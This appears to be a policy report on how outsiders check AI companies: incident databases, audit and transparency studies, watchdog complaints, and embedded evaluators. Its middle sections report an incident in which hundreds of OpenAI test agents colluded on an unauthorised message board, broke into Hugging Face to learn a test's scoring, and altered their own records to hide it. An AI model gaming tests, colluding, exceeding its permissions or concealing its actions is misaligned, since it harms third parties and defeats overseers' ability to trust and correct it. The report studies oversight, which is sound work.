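One lawsuit can produce evidence for another, including private records that no outside test could find. When Elon Musk's case against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had to read entries from his diary to the jury. Reporters wrote about them, and weeks later Florida quoted the entries to argue that OpenAI's leaders had planned as early as 2017 to make a profit.

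A regulator who reads this material should count the original observations rather than the documents. The Raine family's allegations now appear in their own lawsuit, Florida's lawsuit and many news stories, but the evidence for them is still one set of chats.

### How incident databases record cases

Public databases collect such cases so that researchers can search and compare them. Stein and colleagues note that civil-society groups set up several of these databases and fill them from public sources, mainly the news.

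The best-known record of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 percent more than for 2023.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. Software gathers news articles, and an AI model summarises each event and labels it an "incident" if harm has happened or a "hazard" if harm is only possible. The monitor lists Holmen's case as an incident. ChatGPT did produce the false story, but the entry, OECD's *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025), also presents noyb's allegation of a legal violation as fact. No regulator had ruled on the allegation then, and the case was still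 open 20 months later.

Entries can also be several steps from the original evidence. For COMPAS, the AI Incident Database has a report that repeats Privacy International's summary of ProPublica's article, including a misspelling of ProPublica's name. The report is therefore not a second confirmation of the article's findings.

These databases are most useful for identifying risks. One well-documented case proves that a kind of harm can happen, and a group of similar cases may suggest what to test next. Stein and colleagues add that researchers have already used the databases to classify AI risks.

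### Why the counts don't measure frequency

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = total uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Only the middle term, harms per use, measures how dangerous the systems are, and outsiders seldom know the other two. The 56 percent rise in 2024 could therefore reflect either a fall or a rise in harms per use. If people used AI twice as much that year and the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harms per use fell by 22 percent. If that share also doubled because newspapers had become more interested, harms per use fell by 61 percent. If use grew by less than 56 percent and the share stayed the same, harms per use rose.

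Press attention affects the share most. The 44 attorneys general described their own examples as the visible ones with "media-friendly hooks". Reporters are probably more likely to cover a chatbot that calls an innocent man a murderer than one that gives thousands of people slightly wrong tax advice. Holmen also had the support of an experienced campaign group. A victim who told only a local paper, in a language the editors or the software don't cover well, could easily be missing from the records.

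It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Two databases may record the same event, so adding their totals counts it twice. A single entry can also cover many harms. The Grok affair, which involved millions of images, could be one incident. A simple count gives one false biography the same weight as the Hugging Face break-in.

A company or government therefore can't fairly use these totals to show that AI is becoming safer or more dangerous, or that one chatbot is worse than another. The most popular product will usually have the most entries.

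### Reporting in medicine and aviation

Medicine has the same counting problem. In the United States, a drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect must report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, while doctors and patients report voluntarily. The FDA warns that these reports can't show how common a side effect is, because many cases go unreported and some reported cases weren't caused by the drug. But when the reports show a suspicious pattern, the FDA can check it against medical records and insurance data, which show how many people took the drug. It can then add a warning to the label or, in extreme cases, take the drug off the market.

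Aviation puts more effort into each case. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes must ensure an independent investigation, to prevent future accidents rather than to assign blame. Investigators can examine the wreckage and flight recorders, and they send safety recommendations to the responsible authorities. The industry also records flights and hours flown, so it can calculate accident rates. In the United States, pilots can report near misses confidentially to a NASA programme that removes their names.

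Stein and colleagues cite evidence that transport accident investigations have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. They also write that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective action. Both findings suggest that collecting reports achieves little unless somebody has the staff and authority to act on them. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents will likewise achieve little if the AI Office can't investigate the reports it receives.

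The comparison with aviation has limits because harm from AI can be much harder to notice than a plane crash, which has a known time and place. A chatbot may worsen a user's delusions over months without anyone noticing. The nearest thing to a flight recorder is the chat log, which the company holds and outsiders seldom see. The total number of uses is also missing, so Stein and colleagues want governments to ask companies how many people use their models, how much and for what. Companies consider some of those figures commercially sensitive.

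## Checking compliance from public documents

AI companies keep most chat logs private, but they publish policies, test results and promises, and some laws require them to publish more. Outsiders can check these documents against a rule or a pledge.

Suppose a law requires a company to publish a yearly safety report. An outsider can check whether the report exists by looking for it. To check whether it is adequate, someone has to compare it with a standard, such as whether it has enough detail for others to repeat the tests. It is much harder to check whether the company does what the report says, such as running the tests before each release, because the report is the company's own account.

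### Turning promises into scores

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored how well the companies had kept them.

The commitments were vague, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no criteria and wrote down what would count as a yes. For example, to get the point for "empowering" trust and safety teams, a company had to name such a team and document that it had adequate resources or real authority. The researchers then collected what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and criterion, supporting each score with a quotation. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and the whole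 team discussed the rest until it agreed.

That agreement is only roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The companies earned about half the points, so two people scoring at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, with an average of 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but that can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7 percent.)

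A zero means the researchers found no adequate published evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, so a company could meet the other seven without publishing evidence and still score badly. It may have good reason to say little about how it protects its model weights, because the details could help someone steal them.

Some companies also earned points too easily. The average for watermarking and similar labels was 92.2 percent, partly because companies that made no audio or images got those points automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53 percent is therefore the share of criteria that companies had publicly documented, and the share they actually met could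 be higher or lower. The researchers recommend that future commitments state what evidence is enough and require companies to publish it, for example in a report six months after signing.

### Missing audits in New York

The requirements of New York City's Local Law 144 seem much easier to check than a promise to empower a team. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose candidates must have an independent auditor test each tool for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

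For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to look for these documents as a job seeker would. In autumn 2023 the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found, and the consumer group Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. Only 26 replied, but their replies led to two more audit reports. In all, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

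The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, for example because the employer gives the tool's score more weight than any other factor. Two employers could use the same software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to tell anyone, so outsiders can't conclude that about 95 percent of the employers were breaking the law. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

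An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, may have ignored the law, or may have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell a lawful absence from a breach. The study found 14 audit reports among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York. The compliance rate would be 100% if only those 14 employers used tools covered by the law, but only about 10% if half of the 267 did.

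The audits that employers do publish may also be unusually favourable. Auditors report an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that level, and some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Publishing a bad result could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

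A public register entry like those the EU's AI Act requires would let outsiders see and challenge an employer's decision that the law doesn't cover its tool.

### Audits that exist but tell readers little

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, assessed the quality of the published New York audits. They spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits, which employers and software vendors had published in 44 reports by November 2024. In 86 percent of the audits, they couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. In 83 percent, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants.

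Missing data can change the result. Suppose the tool in the example above also assessed 20 people whose sex nobody recorded. Gerchick and colleagues work out the most extreme results by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, and that either none or all of them got through:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Here a is the number of known applicants in the group, s is how many of them were selected, and x is the number of unknown applicants. For women, the selection rate could be from 40/120 to 60/120. If the men's rate stays at 0.5, the impact ratio could be between 0.67 and 1.

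In the audits that reported how much data was missing, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is deliberately extreme. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28 percent could still have been below 0.8.

When an employer has too little real data, the law allows "test data", and some auditors produced it by giving imaginary applicants random scores. Such an audit can contain every required table yet provide no information about the tool. Employers may also pool data with other users of the same software, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

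Most of these practices seem to be legal, so an audit can meet the law's standard but fail the researchers' standard. Anyone who calls an audit inadequate should say which standard they mean.

The result also depends on who checks. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's public auditor, published a review of how the city enforces the law. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The Comptroller didn't establish that all 17 were breaches, but the gap is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

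A lack of experts was only part of the city's problem. According to DLA Piper, the department hadn't used its own workbook for these checks or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints to find offenders, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. Wright and colleagues had written in 2024 that they knew of no complaints under the law. A regulator that relies on complaints needs to make sure people can reach it. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

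### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on how much they disclose, whether or not the law requires disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria, from the sources of training data to how many people use the model. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six.

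The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in a middle group that averaged 36.

The researchers also judge whether what a company publishes on a topic is informative. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the scoring sheet for OpenAI's o3 model, gives the reason for each score. OpenAI got no point for writing that its data processing "includes rigorous filtering to maintain data quality", because the scorers found no substantive information in that statement. The sheet includes an invented example of a sufficient answer, which lists six processing steps in order. The first 20 criteria are all about data, and OpenAI got a point on only one of them, by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it.

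The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but that drop exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the criteria, making several stricter. They also added four companies, including the two that scored 14. Without those two, the average would have been about 46. Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

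The index also partly measures how much effort companies put into reporting. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own reports and discussed them with the researchers. A high score doesn't mean a company behaves well, since it can earn the point on data workers' pay and protection by disclosing that it doesn't know how they are treated.

### The AI Safety Index

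The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on safety twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), FLI staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 headings. They used company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a questionnaire, which five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, though not every expert graded every area. FLI averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the six areas.

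| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

These grades depend much more on judgement than the yes-or-no scores do. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba surely means nothing. One heading covers whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing about policy.

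The Future of Life Institute admits it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also says it is hard to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. For example, xAI fell from D to F in the first edition of the institute's AI Safety Index for which it didn't return the questionnaire, and missing information may explain some of the drop. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely models perform in use.

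The index is more convincing where the experts compared a company's old promises with its new ones. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Readers can accept this without trusting the companies, because both versions of a pledge are the company's own words. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, went much further, saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Comparing documents can't establish a forecast like that.

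Comparing versions of a document requires copies of the old ones. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors were overwriting old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The team began making permanent copies but still lost one report that it hadn't saved properly.

### Checks under the EU's rules

Neither index was designed to check compliance with the EU's Code of Practice. FLI records whether a company has signed it, which is easy to check but doesn't show what the company did afterwards. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. The signatories may already have been more open before they signed.

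Euractiv checked whether the training data summaries required by the AI Act had been published and, to some extent, whether they were adequate. It reported that some were missing and others sketchy. The Stanford scoring sheets show how to check in more detail. But their criteria differ from the Act's, so OpenAI's zeros on training data don't prove that it broke EU law.

The Code itself makes it hard to judge whether a company's disclosures are adequate. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the Code names the stages at which companies must disclose something but largely lets them decide what is relevant. A company can therefore meet the requirements while revealing little.

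One of her examples is OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success at the task, assuming the model could have done it. This is cautious because it is more likely to overstate the danger than to miss it. But another company could count refusals as failures, and its model would then seem less dangerous to a reader who compared only the final scores, even if the two models behaved identically.

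Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where companies have to make such choices, and to require each company to state what it chose. This would make documents from different companies easier to compare, but it wouldn't show whether a company had run its tests as described.

### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

Watchdog groups also accuse individual companies of specific breaches. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's new AI safety law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Companies can face penalties under the law for not following their own published safety frameworks, so outsiders can build a case by comparing what a company promised with what it published about a release.

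OpenAI had supplied part of the evidence when its chief executive announced that the model was the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework sets out how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also listed safeguards including safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities. The Midas Project nevertheless accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments.

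OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". OpenAI itself had announced the release and the rating, so the dispute is about what the framework required at that level and whether the company did it. Outsiders can read the framework as well as OpenAI can, but they can't inspect the safeguards. Fortune reported that a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars in fines and that the case might become the first test of the law. In September, another watchdog group, Not For Private Gain, still said only that "some have claimed" there was a breach.

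A similar complaint might be harder to make now. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared it with the Preparedness Framework and found it weaker. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to having third parties test models, while the new document says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The new document also mostly leaves out models that OpenAI uses internally, and it omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. If a law penalises companies for breaking their own promises, they have a reason to promise less. Outsiders who check only compliance would miss such changes, so they also need to compare successive documents.

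### OpenAI's restructuring commitments

Not For Private Gain's September report is mainly about a different set of promises, the 20 concessions OpenAI made to get the attorneys general of California and Delaware to approve its restructuring. In October 2025 OpenAI completed its change from a company controlled by a non-profit into a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but also a stated public mission. The non-profit still exists, and a committee of its board can delay or stop the release of a model on safety grounds.

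Not For Private Gain, which calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", went through what was known about OpenAI's compliance.

| What OpenAI agreed to | What was publicly known in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Name a second director who sits only on the non-profit's board, within a year | Not done, with the deadline in late October |
| Publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission | First report due soon |
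| Give the non-profit the staff and resources it needs | New staff for grants and general operations, but no sign of any for safety oversight |
| Let the safety committee delay or stop releases | Two formal delays |
| Consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security | Outsiders can't tell |

Anyone can check the first two commitments once their deadlines have passed, because both have visible results. The last is probably the most important, but no public document could easily prove that it was kept, because it concerns the directors' reasons.

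The group tries to infer those reasons from events. It argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". This is evidence of poor judgement about safety, but it doesn't show that directors put profit ahead of the mission, or even that the safety committee knew about the problem at the time.

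The group also criticises OpenAI for leaving the Preparedness Framework unchanged since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. But OpenAI said only that it would "potentially" update the framework after a review, so it may have done one and changed nothing. The Cornell students had the same difficulty interpreting missing audits.

The group's criticism that OpenAI didn't update the framework in time is stronger. The company was also supposed to update it before any model reached a critical level of capability, because the framework didn't yet say what safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity but still hadn't made the update. In August the company said it would do so and would slow its training in the meantime.

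The best evidence that OpenAI was following one of its commitments came from testimony in Elon Musk's case against the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. The group welcomed this but noted that the public still lacks details about when and why the committee stepped in.

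## Investigations inside AI companies

Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's safety committee became public only because Elon Musk sued the company. Outsiders who work temporarily inside a company can read internal records and question staff without a lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic both let outside researchers do this in 2026. No law required them to, and the researchers had to accept terms acceptable to the company. Those terms determine what the researchers see and what the public can read afterwards.

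### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The most detailed public account of such a visit is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR is a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. Two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR.

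The three reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began that evening. They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. In their first draft, they raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data, so the company invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second draft, they noted that the data might be incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them far more data. They published on 26 August, after six days on site.

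The agreement limited them to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The AI agents involved had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw.

| Agreed question | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them? | About 95% of the agents ran on a research model not meant for release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public |
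| What instructions did the agents have? | To solve an ExploitGym task using only the specified flaw; later, other agents sent them requests too |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They began using an unauthorised message board on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 July; activity fell on 12 July, when many runs ended |
| What was their reasoning? | They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined to help the group find a way to cheat |
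| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes; at least 20% showed clear interest in altering their own records, and about 7% did so in small trials |
| Did they work together? | Yes; about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes; an estimated 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into as specified, which led agents to look for ways to cheat |

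METR had earlier published a list of questions that investigators should ask after such an incident. Six of the agreed questions resemble items on that list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about the test. The agreement omitted three items from METR's list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

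The investigators could therefore describe a risk in detail, but they couldn't check whether OpenAI had followed its own safety rules. They were also limited to an agreed period. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July, but both fell outside that period. OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, but checking this was also out of scope.

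### Payment, data and redaction

METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used roughly $400,000 worth in six days. Such credits are less of a temptation than a fee because they cannot be used to pay salaries. But the investigators could not have analysed that much data in the time without them, and they also needed OpenAI to raise its normal limits on how fast they could use the models.

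The team worked mainly from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and unedited written reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. They also couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

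OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The private version for OpenAI had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. As a safeguard, METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. This statement is useful because it comes from people who have seen the removed material. One of the noted redactions seems important because it covers how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which could help explain why the model behaved as it did.

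### What the report added

The public already knew that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face to cheat. METR showed that hundreds of agents had worked together on this, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Some became coordinators and handed out assignments, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

The investigators also found that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and much less to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

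Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that testing a finished model just before release comes too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations. But the incident does support the argument, since nearly all the agents ran on an unreleased model.

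OpenAI published its own report, based partly on METR's work. METR did not see that report beforehand or check its claims, so the two reports are not independent confirmation of each other.

### How much the investigators could verify

OpenAI had selected the data, so the team checked whether OpenAI had left anything out. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, which reduced the share the team could see to a little over 90 percent. To hide an agent from this check, OpenAI would have had to remove both the agent's transcript and its messages. OpenAI supplied both sets of data, so the check is better at catching accidental gaps than a determined cover-up.

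The volume of data was a bigger problem. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute more than 30 working years.

The investigators therefore handed most of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the team could only spot-check. They also tended to side with the agents they were reading about, and one summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

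These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied about the evidence, but METR isn't confident that it would have noticed such lies. Using another company's model for part of the reading would have been a natural check, but OpenAI would then have had to send its most sensitive records to a competitor.

The humans also misread things. During their first two visits, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in the agents' project. On the third visit, they learned that it referred to an agent heavily involved in organising the others. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, that mistake could easily have reached the public. The counts of agents and messages are the most reliable part of the report, since the team could check them against the data.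 The report's descriptions of what the agents were thinking depend much more on the AI summaries.

### The pull of future access

METR admits in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. These considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. The investigators also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI, but METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

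Critics see this as a basic weakness of the arrangement. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the evaluators' own standard for independence cannot deal with the way the prospect of future access can influence current evaluations. An evaluator who refuses a fee may still need the company to invite them back. The Gujarat auditors had a similar problem, because a factory could replace any auditor who reported bad news.

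METR argues in its defence that without an invitation its staff would have had no transcripts to read, and that the invitations will stop if every company that invites investigators comes to regret it. METR also points out that OpenAI answered questions openly and twice provided more data after the team criticised the data it had.

Both sides have a point. The report contains a lot that OpenAI must have found unwelcome, including the agents' tampering with their own records, so METR clearly didn't bury the main findings. Any softening is more likely to be in the wording, where readers can't detect it, so METR's numbers deserve more weight than its praise of the exercise as "an excellent precedent".

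### Testing Anthropic's claim about its own risk

METR's other main investigation examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. METR published its assessment on 20 October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

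METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But METR based this mostly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. A company can't rely on those limits while it works to make its models more capable. METR called the evidence in Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

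METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This is some of the clearest evidence that inside access can change an assessment, although the public can't check METR's conclusion because the examples remain secret.

Anthropic had announced five days earlier that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). So METR published strong criticism of Anthropic just as it was gaining much deeper access there, which is evidence against the suspicion that evaluators always go easy on their hosts. A better test will be whether METR still has that access after several critical reports.

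### The September pledges

The Hugging Face break-in led company heads to make much larger promises. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment of its models and safety practices. Sam Altman then promised on 12 September that outside evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for outside evaluators inside AI companies.

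An embedded evaluator is an independent evaluator who works inside a company for a period with some of the access its staff have. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is weaker than a promise to host embedded evaluators, since a company could keep it without letting any evaluator work inside the company.

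On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published an open letter on how to make such work credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, give them other significant business or make any payment depend on the findings, and the evaluators disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
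2. Companies host several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
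4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, and evaluators have funding that will survive such results.
5. Evaluators get access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, though not to customers' sensitive data.

More than 100 people initially signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics. Several other signatories, including Buolamwini, Casper and Ho, have run experiments relevant to outside oversight. The signatories ask for much of what METR lacked at OpenAI in the summer, when OpenAI could redact anything non-public and METR had to request its data.

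Others asked for more time as well as more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would start with how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September, proposes organising the work around specific safety claims that evaluators would try to verify or disprove. This would make an embedded evaluation more like an audit, because evaluators would have a fixed statement to test.

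OpenAI set out its own preferences for safety assessments on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they cover four areas and seven principles, including that the company should have time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw, because attackers could exploit it if they read about it before it was fixed. It makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because a software update can't fix that.

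### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

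The table compares the Forum's conditions with terms that the evaluators have described or OpenAI has published.

| | The Forum's conditions | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as highly privileged employees doing similar work | Transluce: a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents. Apollo: selected models, data, records and staff. METR: checkpoints and records from one training run |
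| Duration | No minimum | Transluce: six weeks. Apollo: four months, with a team of six |
| Redaction | For a limited time, to protect a short list of interests | Transluce: OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo: OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Payment | None that depends on findings, and no other significant business | Transluce: none, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace. METR: its standard policy is to take no payment but accept free credits |
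| Publication | Findings and evidence, under the evaluator's editorial control | Transluce: its own report, but no results on internal-only models. Apollo: two reports, with limits on what it can use from conversations with staff |

The largest shortfall is in access, which Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each person Transluce sends. In return, Transluce may publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. That list would be useful to a regulator deciding what to ask for itself.

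The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. If Transluce discovered similar behaviour in an unreleased model, it could give the full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public. Being able to report directly to that committee does meet part of the Forum's third condition, though.

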